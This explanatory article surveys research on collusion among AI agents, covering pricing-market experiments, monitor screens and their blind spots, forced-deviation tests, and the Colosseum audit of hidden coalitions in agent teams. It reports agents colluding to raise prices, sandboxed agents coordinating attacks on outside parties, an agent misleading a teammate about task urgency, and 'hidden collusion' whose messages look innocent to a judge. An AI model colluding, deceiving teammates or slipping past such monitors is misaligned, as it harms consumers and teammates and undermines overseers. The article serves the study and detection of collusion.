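# Detecting and penalising collusion among AI agents, and what it does to the colluders' earnings

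## What collusion among AI agents is and how its gains are measured

Collusion is coordination by two or more agents that breaks the rules or undermines the purpose of a system and benefits them at others' expense. Economists and lawyers have long studied it among firms that fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Researchers now also study it among AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions. Some of these agents set prices, bid or trade for competing owners, and others work in teams that split a large job. In either setting, a few agents can sometimes earn more by coordinating than by behaving as the system requires.

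Whether a penalty leaves colluding AI agents worse off depends on what counts as collusion and on the baseline their earnings are compared with, neither of which is fully settled.

### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate about it. If two chatbots acting for rival firms emailed each other and settled on a higher price, the emails would be evidence of a conspiracy. Tacit collusion arises when the parties watch and respond to each other's moves, with no agreement or message. The usual example is two petrol stations on opposite sides of a street. Each owner matches the other's posted price, including any cut, so neither has much reason to cut first.

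Both examples appear in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. According to the paper, the law in the major economies punishes the emails but mostly tolerates the matching signs, largely because lawmakers assumed that independent firms would struggle to sustain tacit collusion. Tacit collusion may be easier to sustain with software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms spread from 2017. The study found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond, Chan and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude, although margins are only indirect evidence of how the algorithms set prices.

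In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated price competition among Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error a value for each action in each situation. The agents learned to charge well above the competitive price without exchanging messages, though they typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Language-model agents, whose decisions come from a large language model given a prompt and a history, start with a good deal of general knowledge and skip most of that learning. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that under some deployments they keep prices high even when rivals sell identical goods, a market in which standard learning algorithms often end up at the competitive price.

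The line between explicit and tacit collusion can blur with AI agents. If two firms use the same model, their prices may move together because the same program sets both, without the agents exchanging messages or perhaps even observing each other.

### Two definitions, and what each leaves out

Coordination can hurt somebody without being collusion. Two friends who improve a business plan over dinner make life harder for its future competitors, and society regards that as fair competition. A team of coding agents that splits up a task is doing what its owner built it to do, while two pricing agents that split up the customers of rival shops are not, although the coordination may look much the same from outside. Hammond and colleagues point out that no universal definition of collusion exists, and call it unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their definition does not specify who must find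 the cooperation unwanted. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists distinguishing collusion from acceptable coordination in practice among the field's open problems.

One attempt at a more exact definition goes back to *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed how the term was commonly used. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, restate it as three conditions: a secret agreement, an intention to work together for mutual benefit, and a benefit at the expense of at least one victim.

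This describes a human cartel well, but it leaves out the petrol stations, which never agree on anything, and it is hard to apply to simple algorithms, since nobody can confidently say that they have intentions. It also leaves out harmful coordination that the agents do not hide. In 2026, agents that OpenAI had confined to sandboxes built a communication channel that nobody had intended and used it to coordinate attacks on outside parties, including Hugging Face. People readily called this collusion. Yet a participant in the forum debate around the LessWrong post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* noted that investigators had found the agents seldom seemed to be trying to evade human detection. Secrecy is also not enough to make coordination collusion, since nobody accuses friends who secretly plan a surprise party of colluding.

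Foxabbott and colleagues dropped secrecy and intention from their definition, under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. Formally, the definition compares an old set of strategies with a new one. The new set is weakly collusive relative to the old one if it gives every colluder a higher payoff and every victim a lower one. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both sets are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

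This definition no longer mentions rules. Suppose a monitor catches an AI agent hacking a data centre and alerts a human, who shuts the agent down. The monitor and the human are better off and the hacker is worse off, so under a literal reading of the definition they have colluded against it. The LessWrong post uses this case to show that everyone can claim to be the victim. Rose and colleagues instead doubt that language models have payoffs coherent enough for the comparison, and they note that the harm in the Hugging Face incident fell on a party outside the group of agents. Their own definition requires communication followed by harmful action, and the platform's operator decides what counts as harmful. Observing another agent's past actions counts as communication, so the definition still covers some tacit collusion.

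The other definition depends on what the system's designer intended. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, a simulation study of misinformation and online shopping fraud, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) define collusion as secret coordination between two or more agents that deviates from the designer's intended rules in order to subvert the system's goals and benefit the agents at others' expense. The coordination may be explicit or tacit. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses nearly the same wording and adds that AI systems may collude without explicit malicious intent.

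This definition solves the problem of the monitor and the hacker, because the monitor is doing what the designer intended. But it still requires secrecy, and it is odd to call the matching of two public price signs secret. The definition is also hard to apply where no designer exists, as in an open market, or where the designer failed to foresee a harm. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offers agents hidden tools that put the other players at a disadvantage without violating the mechanics of the game. Someone who checked only the mechanics would find nothing wrong, but using the tools is collusive under the payoff-based definition because it harms the other players.

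A definition that covers all these cases cannot require secrecy or intention. It must require a breach of the system's rules or purpose, which excludes the monitor example, and a loss to someone outside the group, which excludes the birthday party example.

### Bertrand and Cournot markets

Most experiments that measure collusion use one of two textbook markets. In a Bertrand market, each firm sets a price and supplies as much as customers choose to buy from it. This model suits sellers who can restock or expand quickly. In a Cournot market, each firm sets a quantity and sells all of it at the price customers will pay for the total supply. This model suits industries that must plan production far ahead.

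Colluders in a Bertrand market keep prices up directly, while those in a Cournot market cut output to raise the price. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) describes firms run by the language model GPT-4. The leading firms cut production, and average prices ended between 12% and 32% above the competitive level. Every firm earned at least its competitive profit, and the smallest gained the most in relative terms, earning more than twice the competitive figure.

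In either market, gains from collusion are measured against two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly benchmark is the outcome that maximises the firms' joint profit, which *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) computes from the prices a single owner of all the products would charge.

### A worked example

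Several recent experiments with language models share one Bertrand market. It has two firms, a unit cost of 1, and products that are similar but not identical. The number of units that firm 1 sells in a round is

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 2 stands for the quality of each product, and the 0.25 for how far customers see the products as different. The final 1 in the denominator represents the choice to buy nothing, and the 100 only sets the scale.

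The competitive price in this market is 1.473, which is above the cost of 1 because a firm that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its own customers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) shows that a firm's best price must equal cost plus 0.25 ÷ (1 − s), where s is the firm's share of all potential customers. At 1.473 each firm sells 47.14 units, so s is 0.4714 and the formula gives 1 + 0.25 ÷ 0.5286 = 1.473. Profit per firm is 0.473 × 47.14, or 22.30.

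A single owner of both firms would charge 1.925. Each firm would then sell only 36.49 units but earn 0.925 on each unit, for a profit of 33.75.

In a single round, each firm has a reason to undercut the high price. If one firm stays at 1.925 and the other cuts to about 1.66, then under the demand formula the firm that cuts earns a profit of about 41.2. Its rival earns about 20, which is less than either would earn in open competition. The high price therefore lasts only if each firm expects to lose later what it would gain by cutting now, usually because the other would retaliate.

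### The profit-gain index

To say how far a pair of agents has moved from competition towards monopoly, researchers use an index:

profit-gain index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

On this index, zero means competitive profit and one means full collusion. According to *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), a negative value means the firms earned less than the competitive benchmark. The paper gives benchmark prices for three firms of about 1.37 under competition and 2.00 under full collusion. Because these benchmarks change with the number of firms, the index is better than raw profit for comparing results.

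In the price-setting experiments of the ICML position paper, agents built on a small DeepSeek reasoning model and told only to maximise profit each earned 27.36 per round. The index is (27.36 − 22.30) ÷ (33.75 − 22.30) = 5.06 ÷ 11.45 = 0.442, so the agents captured about 44% of the available gain. The numerator, 5.06, is the collusive gain, which is profit from collusion minus profit at the competitive benchmark, before any penalty.

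| Outcome with two firms | Average price | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.473 | 47.14 | 22.30 | 0 |
| Agents told to maximise profit | 1.669 | 43.52 | 27.36 | 0.442 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.925 | 36.49 | 33.75 | 1 |
| Agents told to avoid collusion and given a definition of a cartel | 2.068 | 28.81 | 22.44 | 0.013 |

The last row shows that the index can mislead when read alone. Customers paid more than the monopoly price on average, even though the index was 0.013, which suggests almost perfect competition. The index was low because the agents priced so badly that they lost the profit.

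A high index does not prove collusion, because economists count high prices as collusive only when a scheme of reward and punishment sustains them. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier simulations in which agents drifted away from the competitive outcome even though they had no memory and so could not punish anyone. Those agents may have failed to learn. The index also usually averages over firms, which hides any unequal division of the gain, such as the one in the GPT-4 Cournot market.

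### Wealth, welfare and being worse off

An agent's net payoff is its earnings after fines, lost deposits and rounds of exclusion, and its wealth is the sum of its net payoffs over a run. The DeepSeek experiments ran for 300 rounds, so an agent earning 27.36 a round accumulates 8,208, compared with 6,690 at the competitive benchmark.

Welfare here means payoff or surplus, as in economics, and always refers to a named group. If the two firms in the worked example move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, they gain about 23 per round between them. Consumers lose about 39, by the standard surplus formula for this kind of demand, so the combined welfare of firms and consumers falls by about 16. These figures are amounts of money in a simulated market. The studies do not measure the felt wellbeing of AI agents or anyone else.

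"Worse off" can then mean three different things. Suppose a monitor fines each DeepSeek agent 3 per round and the agents keep colluding as before. Each keeps 24.36, which is less than the 27.36 it would earn from undetected collusion but more than the 22.30 it would earn at the competitive benchmark. Collusion therefore still pays, even for agents that the monitor catches every time. A fine of 6 would leave each agent with 21.36, less than it would earn at the competitive benchmark. According to Idowu and colleagues, the purpose of sanctions is to push the expected payoff from collusion below the payoff from compliance.

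However, the competitive benchmark is calculated, and real agents may not reach it even when they behave honestly. When the experimenters told the DeepSeek agents to minimise prices, they earned 15.01 each. An agent that prices this clumsily when honest could earn more by colluding, even after paying the fine of 6, so a simulation should also run the same agents without collusion.

The remaining comparison is between colluders and honest agents in the same system, and either group can be ahead before any fine is paid. In the worked example, the firm that undercuts earns twice as much as the one that holds to the cartel price. When colluders earn less than an honest competitor, the market itself may therefore be the cause, and the gap is little evidence of the penalty's effect. In the game with secret tools, the honest players are at a disadvantage, so a fine could leave the colluders poorer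 than if they had played honestly but still richer than the players they harmed. Cooperative teams have no market profit to compare. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing agents that divide tasks among themselves, instead measures both the coalition's advantage over the other agents and regret, which is how far the outcome falls short of the best one available for the stated objective.

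## Detecting collusion from prices, quantities and responses

A monitor has to find colluding agents before anyone can fine them, and tacit colluders leave no messages to read. The monitor has to rely instead on market records of the prices or quantities each agent chose and how it responded to the others. The easiest method is to search these records for patterns that honest competition seldom produces. Researchers have also tried provoking one agent to see whether its rival punishes it, and measuring how strongly the agents' choices depend on each other.

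### From the market record to a flag

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a simulated Cournot market with two firms and two products. A language model runs each firm and decides every round how much of each product to make. The monitor logs each round's quantities, prices and market shares, which are all public.

The detector, called the Oracle, is an ordinary program with no language model. It computes a few statistics from the history and compares them with fixed thresholds. If the statistics pass the thresholds, for instance because a firm stays unusually specialised in a concentrated market, the Oracle opens a case that records the evidence and the rule at issue. A separate program then checks which responses the published rules allow, starting with a public warning that costs the firm nothing and rising to fines and suspension.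 Every case and response goes into a log that nobody can edit, so an outsider can replay the decisions.

The researchers set the thresholds in advance from the competitive and monopoly benchmarks and refined them in pilot runs. They would rather miss some collusion in the early rounds than flag honest firms. To find the competitive benchmark, they calculated each firm's most profitable output given the other's, and repeated the calculation until neither output changed.

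That calculation requires knowing demand and every firm's costs, which are easy to obtain in a simulation but rarely available outside one. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) addresses the harder case where a regulator does not know what the agents are maximising, and frames the decision as a statistical test of whether they behave competitively.

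### Four screens

The Oracle uses four screens. One looks for synchronous moves. For each firm and product it computes

change = (output this round − output last round) ÷ output last round

and raises a flag when at least K firms change their output by X% or more in the same direction. The operator chooses K and X. With only two firms, K has to be 2 for the screen to mean anything. The suspicion is that firms that cut output together are raising the price together, but they may also be reacting to the same news. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, a review of how economists and courts treat the subject, point out that a rise in every firm's costs leads to uniformly higher prices even under competition.

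Another screen looks for a collapse of variation between firms. For one product in one round,

dispersion = standard deviation of the firms' outputs ÷ mean of the firms' outputs

The screen raises a flag when dispersion stays below a threshold for L rounds in a row. A cartel that agreed on equal shares would trigger it, but so would two honest firms with identical costs, because they produce the same amount at the competitive benchmark, which makes dispersion zero.

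Concentration is measurable with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares in one product:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With two firms it runs from 0.5, when they split the market evenly, to 1, when one firm has all of it. The last screen measures specialisation, using the coefficient of variation, or CV, of a single firm's output across its products:

CV = standard deviation of the firm's outputs ÷ mean of the firm's outputs

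A firm that makes equal amounts of two products has a CV of 0, and a firm that makes only one of them has a CV of 1. High values of both HHI and CV suggest that the firms have divided the market, each leaving one product to the other firm.

Honest firms also specialise to some extent in whatever they can make cheaply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore measure HHI and CV relative to the competitive benchmark for the same costs:

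excess = (observed value − competitive value) ÷ competitive value

After each run, they use these excesses to rate the outcome on a five-step scale. For the CV, they use the more specialised of the two firms. The rating covers the whole run and is separate from the flags the Oracle raises on individual cases during the run.

| Tier | Reached if either excess is high enough | Or if both are |
|---|---|---|
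| 0, no evidence | neither is above 0 | |
| 1, mild | any positive excess below tier 2 | |
| 2, moderate | CV above 0.25, or HHI above 0.15 | |
| 3, strong | CV above 0.75, or HHI above 0.50 | CV above 0.50 and HHI above 0.30 |
| 4, severe | CV above 1.50, or HHI above 0.80 | CV above 1.00 and HHI above 0.50 |

The excess CV is undefined when neither firm's costs differ between the two products, because the competitive CV is then zero. The scale suits markets in which each firm has a cost advantage in one of the products.

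### A severe pattern with no extra profit

The market comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), in which two firms run by OpenAI's GPT-4o compete for 50 rounds. The firms can't communicate, and neither is told how many competitors it has. The price of each product is 100 minus half the two firms' combined output of it. Firm 1 can make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, while firm 2's costs are the reverse. Each firm can make at most 100 units a round across both products.

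At the competitive benchmark, a firm's best output of a product is 100 minus its unit cost, minus half of what its rival makes. If x is the output of the firm with the lower cost and y the output of the other, then

x = 60 − y/2 and y = 50 − x/2

The solution is x = 46.7 and y = 26.7. Total output is 73.3, so the price is 63.33. Each firm earns 23.33 × 46.67 on its cheaper product and 13.33 × 26.67 on the other, or about 1,444 a round.

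Lin and colleagues report that in 8 of 10 runs, each firm instead settled on making roughly 80 units of the product it could make more cheaply and 5 of the other. Total output of each product is then 85, and the price is 57.50. Each firm earns 17.50 × 80 plus 7.50 × 5, or about 1,437.

The market shares in each product are 80/85 and 5/85, so the HHI is 0.886 + 0.003, or 0.89, compared with 0.54 at the competitive benchmark. A firm's two outputs have a mean of 42.5 and a standard deviation of 37.5, so the CV is 0.88, compared with 0.27 at the benchmark. The excesses are 0.66 for HHI and 2.24 for CV, which put both screens far into the severe tier.

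| Costs and outcome | Outputs of each firm | HHI | CV | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite costs, competitive benchmark | 46.7 and 26.7 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 63.33 | 1,444 |
| Opposite costs, reported split | 80 and 5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 57.50 | 1,437 |
| Opposite costs, monopoly benchmark | 60 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 70.00 | 1,800 |
| All costs 50, competitive benchmark | 33.3 and 33.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 66.67 | 1,111 |
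| All costs 50, monopoly output shared evenly | 25 and 25 | 0.5 | 0 | 75.00 | 1,250 |

Yet the firms earned nothing extra by dividing the market this way. Their profit-gain index is about −0.02, and customers paid about 9% less than under competition. The reported outputs are approximate, and with 79 units instead of 80 the profit would be 1,462, so it is safest to conclude that the split left profits near the competitive level. Firms can therefore show a strong collusive pattern without profiting from it. A fine based on the pattern alone would push these firms well below their competitive earnings, even though they had gained nothing at anyone's expense.

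The last two rows show the opposite failure. When all costs are 50, two firms can raise their profits by about an eighth by cutting output together, without changing either the HHI or the CV. Lin and colleagues found that firms with identical costs did occasionally approach the monopoly level of total output.

A price-setting experiment in the same paper also suggests that HHI is an unreliable sign of collusion. The two firms could invest to lower their costs, and in 7 of 10 runs one firm pulled so far ahead that it took over both products. That produces a very high HHI without any coordination. In one run the firms charged the same price, above the competitive level, and split the profits evenly, which gives the lowest possible HHI for two firms.

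In the market with opposite costs, the HHI always equals (1 + CV²) ÷ 2 when the firms mirror each other, so a flag on one measure adds no evidence to a flag on the other. An operator who cares about harm to customers should at least compare prices with the competitive benchmark as well.

The split may still deserve attention as an early warning of harm, though not as proof of it. Competition authorities treat market division as illegal in itself, and once each firm has a product nearly to itself, it can raise the price by producing less. In one run, a firm did find the monopoly output for its product, while the other kept producing too much.

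### Failing to compete is different from colluding

Chassang and Ortner offer a stricter way to judge such a market. They define a firm's behaviour as competitive if it maximises the firm's current profit, given the other firms' behaviour. A regulator can then check whether any plausible combination of costs and demand would make the observed behaviour competitive.

The firms in the 80/5 split fail this standard. If firm 1 cut its output of product A from 80 to 57.5 and changed nothing else, its profit would rise from 1,437 to about 1,691. Its rival, which sells a few units of the same product, would gain too. A cartel has to deter profitable deviations that hurt other members, but the rival would have no reason to punish this one. The agents seem simply to have stopped looking for something better, which fits Lin and colleagues' observation that the agents rarely explored alternatives.

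Chassang and Ortner warn against treating every failure to compete as collusion. A firm may make mistakes or have wrong beliefs about its rivals. In some industries, what looks like a failure to compete may even be sensible. For example, a firm that becomes more efficient with practice might sell below cost today to lower its costs later.

Some tests for collusion are "safe", meaning that a competitive firm's probability of passing approaches 1 as the data grow, whatever the economic conditions. Screening with these tests does not hurt competitive industries or create new ways to sustain a cartel, even if firms adapt to it. But a safe test catches only behaviour that has no plausible competitive explanation.

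The usefulness of a flag also depends on the law. In 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the three largest tobacco companies without evidence of an express agreement. The companies had charged nearly identical prices for over a decade and changed them in tandem. Courts have since put more weight on overt communication, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007 parallel conduct alone does not get a plaintiff access to a company's internal documents. Chassang and Ortner think that a company's failure of a safe test might be enough to get that access. They also see uses for statistical evidence outside court, such as negotiating a settlement or encouraging a cartel member to confess.

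### Forcing a deviation

If collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment, the most direct test is to make one agent deviate and observe the other's response. Calvano and colleagues forced one of their Q-learning agents to cut its price, and the other retaliated for a while before both gradually returned to the high price.

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) applies the idea to financial trading. Two agents each have 100 units of the same asset and must sell them all within ten periods. In each period, both agents receive the same price per unit, which is the previous price minus 0.002 times the total number of units they sell. The price then falls permanently by 0.001 for each unit sold. An agent's cost is the starting value of its holding minus what it received for it.

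Each agent has a reason to sell early, before the other drives the price down. If both instead sell evenly, at 10 units per period, both do better at buyers' expense. This even schedule is the cooperative benchmark, and the Nash equilibrium is the competitive one.

Ten pairs of agents trained for 40,000 episodes each with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Each agent could see the price history and its own actions, but not its rival's trades or holdings. All ten pairs ended with costs below the competitive benchmark but above the cooperative one. In the opening periods, they sold less than competitive agents would.

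The researchers then looked for punishment as follows:

1. They averaged the trained agents' sales into a fixed schedule and trained new agents to trade against it. The new agents found a more profitable schedule in every run, which showed that an agent could gain by deviating if its rival did not react.
2. They went back to the original pairs and forced one agent to make only the first trade of that more profitable schedule. From the second period on, it followed its own learned behaviour again.
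3. They ran the same deviation twice, once with the rival free to respond and once with the rival held to its original sales.

Comparing the costs gives two quantities:

gain from deviating = cost without deviation − cost with deviation and no response

loss from punishment = cost with deviation and response − cost with deviation and no response

The response deters the deviation if the loss is at least as large as the gain. The loss was larger in all 10,000 comparisons, which covered ten pairs, both choices of deviator and 500 test episodes for each combination. The rival sold more than usual in periods 2 to 5, while the deviator still had units left to sell, and less than usual later.

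Self-protection against a falling price does not explain the rival's response well. The researchers sampled thousands of similar selling schedules that the rival could have followed, and some would have earned it more while hurting the deviator less. Its actual response left its own average payoff about the same as if it had not reacted. The researchers also derived how much of its selling the rival would have to move to a different time to wipe out the deviator's gain, and it moved more than that in every run.

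The training history fits the same account. Trades resembling the tested deviation, and the extra selling that followed them, became more common until around episode 18,000 and then declined. During training, the agents also tried selling more and less than the competitive amount in every period where they had a choice, and the pairs' joint costs repeatedly came close to the competitive benchmark. This is evidence that the agents had not merely failed to discover competition.

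This is good evidence that these agents learned to deter one particular deviation. But the market had almost no random price movement, so the 500 episodes for a given pair were nearly identical, and the 10,000 comparisons amount to ten trained pairs tested in two directions. The adjustments were also tiny, on the order of hundredths of a unit per period out of a holding of 100. With ordinary price noise, an observer would struggle to see them, and the agents themselves might fail to react. Koulouris and Campajola propose testing stronger noise, more agents and other deviations next.

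Failing to find punishment also does not rule out collusion. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports that simulated sellers reached prices above the competitive level even when each could observe only its own price. Such a seller has no direct way to detect a rival's price cut and punish it. Punishment might also appear only after a deviation that the investigator did not try.

Finally, someone has to be able to force the deviation. A regulator cannot order a firm to undercut its rivals in a live market as an experiment, but it could test copies of the agents in a simulation. Chassang and Ortner note that access to an algorithm's code makes it possible in principle to assess its tendency to collude. They also recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software lowered a car's emissions only during tests.

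### Dependence between actions

Another approach needs no intervention and no theory of the market. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, use the mutual information between two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one agent's action helps in predicting the other's. If X and Y are the two actions, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

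where p(x, y) is how often the pair of actions x and y occurs together, p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs at all, and the sum covers every possible pair.

Suppose two sellers each choose a high price half the time and a low price half the time. Their mutual information is 0 if they choose independently, about 0.03 bits if they match 60% of the time, about 0.53 bits if they match 90% of the time, and 1 bit if they always match. Estimates from a short record tend to be above zero even for independent agents, so an operator would need runs of similar length with honest agents to set a threshold.

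Bonjour and colleagues report that the measure is a good indication of collusion and can detect different degrees of it. They also extended it to games such as poker, where players act in turn and see only part of the state. The method suits these games because the rules forbid players to share information. If two players' actions depend on each other more than the visible play explains, they have probably shared some information.

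Mutual information is harder to interpret in markets, because two honest sellers that raise prices whenever their shared supplier does will also have high mutual information. The usual remedy is to measure only the dependence that remains after accounting for what both agents could observe, but in a market this can remove the evidence of collusion too. If two tacit colluders each respond to past prices according to a learned rule, their current choices may be independent given those prices, even though the rules sustain a high price.

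The method may also miss a successful cartel. If both sellers charge the monopoly price in every round, neither price varies, so the mutual information is zero. The same is true of two firms that produce 80 and 5 units in every round. A lack of dependence between agents' actions therefore does not show that they are competing. Dependence can show that two agents' choices are connected, but not why they are connected or who gained.

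Later researchers have looked for the connection inside the agents. Rose and colleagues train simple classifiers (probes) on the models' internal activations and combine the results across a group. Their summary on the forum LessWrong, *Detecting collusion through multi-agent interpretability*, presents five ways of doing so. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) reports that colluding pairs share internal content that no other agent in the group has, which is closer to direct evidence of coordination than a resemblance between two price series. However, its detection method requires access to the activations and agents that are all copies of the same model, and it assumes that no two honest agents share content the others lack. It therefore would not work on competing firms that buy their models from different AI companies.

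## Detecting a hidden coalition in a cooperative team

Market screens fail in a cooperative team because its members are supposed to coordinate. If three coding agents each take a different part of a program, their actions depend strongly on each other and each agent specialises almost completely, so a screen would flag them even though they are working as intended.

If the operator can express the team's purpose as a score, a monitor can instead compare the score the team reached with the score it could have reached, and then check which agents chose poorly from their options. *Colosseum* applies this method to teams of language-model agents.

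### The team's objective and the coalition's

The framework treats a team's job as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, or DCOP. The operator lists the decisions to make, the one agent that owns each decision, and the options open to it. Scoring functions then award or deduct points for combinations of decisions, and the team's score is their sum:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

where x is the full list of decisions. When several assistants schedule a meeting, for example, each decision is a time slot. One function for each pair of assistants awards points if their slots match, and others reflect each person's calendar and preferences. An agent usually knows only the functions that involve its own decisions or its neighbours', so the agents have to talk to each other to find a good combination.

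This model of teamwork is narrow because each agent makes its decisions in a single step. That simplicity means an auditor can often work out the best possible score, and can quickly recompute the score after changing one agent's choice. Both are much harder in games with many moves.

A coalition is a group of at least two agents that also pursue a hidden objective. Its members behave as if they were maximising

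(1 − λ) × team score + λ × hidden objective

where λ is 0 for an honest agent and 1 for an agent that cares only about the hidden objective. No such number exists inside a language model. It summarises how strongly the agent's instructions and conversations pull it away from the team's goal.

*Colosseum* formally defines a coalition as colluding if its choices leave the team's score at least some amount Δ below the best possible score. The best score is often unknown in practice, so the auditor can instead use the score the same team reaches without collusion.

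The definition covers only harm that the score includes. A coalition of scheduling assistants might leak someone's private calendar and still book the ideal slot. To register that, the operator has to add a penalty to the objective:

team score = task score − ρ × leak

where leak is 1 if the agents disclosed protected information and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the number of points deducted. Anyone who uses this method therefore has to foresee what a coalition might damage.

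### A worked example

Suppose agents A, B and C each choose one of four tasks in a software project. The table gives the points each agent would earn for the team on each task. If two agents choose the same task, neither earns any points.

| Agent | Code | Tests | Documentation | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Of the 64 possible combinations, the best puts A on the code, B on the tests and C on the documentation, for 10 + 8 + 6 = 24 points. B and C earn 14 of those. If B and C secretly agree to favour each other, C leaves the code to B and B leaves the tests to C, which earns the pair 9 + 7 = 16. B also tells A that the documentation is urgent, so A writes it and earns 2 points, although the review would have earned A 5.

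Overall regret is the share of the best possible score that the team lost:

overall regret = (best score − actual score) ÷ best score = (24 − 18) ÷ 24 = 0.25

Each agent also has its own regret, which is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. A could have earned 5, so its regret is 3. B and C could not have done better, so theirs is 0. Coalition advantage compares the two sides:

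coalition advantage = mean regret of the other agents − mean regret of the coalition = 3 − 0 = 3

A positive value means that the colluders made better use of their options than their teammates did.

| Allocation | Points for A | Points for B and C | Team score | Overall regret | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the team | 10 | 14 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| B codes, C tests, A reviews | 5 | 16 | 21 | 0.125 | 0 |
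| B codes, C tests, A documents | 2 | 16 | 18 | 0.25 | 3 |

The middle row shows a weakness of coalition advantage as a measure. B and C have taken A's best task and halved A's points, yet the measure is zero because A is choosing the best remaining task. It rises to 3 only when A also chooses badly, which earns B and C nothing extra. The zero depends on how the environment scores an agent for choosing a task that another has already claimed. If A could still get full credit for code that B had claimed, A's regret and the coalition advantage in the middle row would both be 5.

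Overall regret reflects the harm in both cases, but it does not show who caused it. Two clumsy agents could harm the team just as much.

The colluders earn 16 − 14 = 2 points more here than they would by acting honestly, but neither measure gives this gain. An operator can find it only by running the same team without the coalition. The gain is also not always enough to make them collude. If their hidden objective is their own combined points, the best allocation for the team is worth 24 − 10λ to them and the middle row is worth 21 − 5λ, so they prefer to collude only when λ is above 0.6.

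### What happened when two agents got a private channel

*Colosseum* has three simulated workplaces, in which agents discuss their plans before committing to their choices. In Jira, named after the project-management program, agents claim software tasks that suit their skills and available hours. Teams there typically have six members, two of them in the coalition. In Hospital, one agent per department schedules patients through a week of treatments, and a "provisioner" agent moves supplies between hospitals. In the third, agents arrange meetings.

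The central experiment, in Jira, gives two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. Their task and instructions are otherwise the same as in a control run, so any difference comes from the channel. The newest version covers 19 models, with ten pairs of runs for each. A language model judge also reads the messages and rates the signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

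The private channel raised the judge's ratings by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised coalition advantage by 0.31 points, but the interval of −0.52 to 1.19 is compatible with no effect. Across the models, agents with a private channel talked more like colluders but did not reliably end up ahead of their teammates. Smaller models tended to show more collusion in their actions than larger ones.

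Agents running Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct model gained a larger advantage when the experimenters told them to maximise their coalition's reward than when the experimenters also urged them to deceive and manipulate.

In Hospital, coalitions that included the provisioner reliably achieved the aims the experimenters had given them, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed. The provisioner made the difference because it controls supplies that every department needs. Some coalitions with the provisioner were told to enrich themselves while leaving the team's total score roughly unchanged, and they did both. An operator who watched only the team's score would have seen nothing unusual, which is a good reason to measure coalition advantage as well, despite its blind spot.

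### When messages and actions disagree

The first version of *Colosseum*, from February 2026, highlighted GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its coalitions increased their advantage by 18.5% over the baseline, although the judge found little sign of collusion in their messages. The researchers called this "hidden collusion".

The newest version replaces that figure with a larger test of the same model, using 50 pairs of runs. The private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 points (confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30), while the judge's rating rose by only 0.13. The pattern held, but the evidence is weak. The researchers describe the result as exploratory. They chose this model because its advantage had looked high in the survey of 19, and in a survey of that many models a few will stand out by chance. The 50 pairs also appear to include the ten that led to the choice, which would push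 the estimate up.

Agents based on Kimi-K2, by contrast, discussed collusion without gaining from it, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". In one run, an agent that nobody had told to collude wrote to its partner that it would publicly claim a task so that a third agent would switch to a different one. It later congratulated its partner on how well their strategy was working.

The colluders did not take better tasks that were open to them. To check whether such a coalition fails because its teammates have already taken the best tasks, the researchers let the colluders choose first, and also calculated their regret using only the tasks still available to them. Neither change made much difference.

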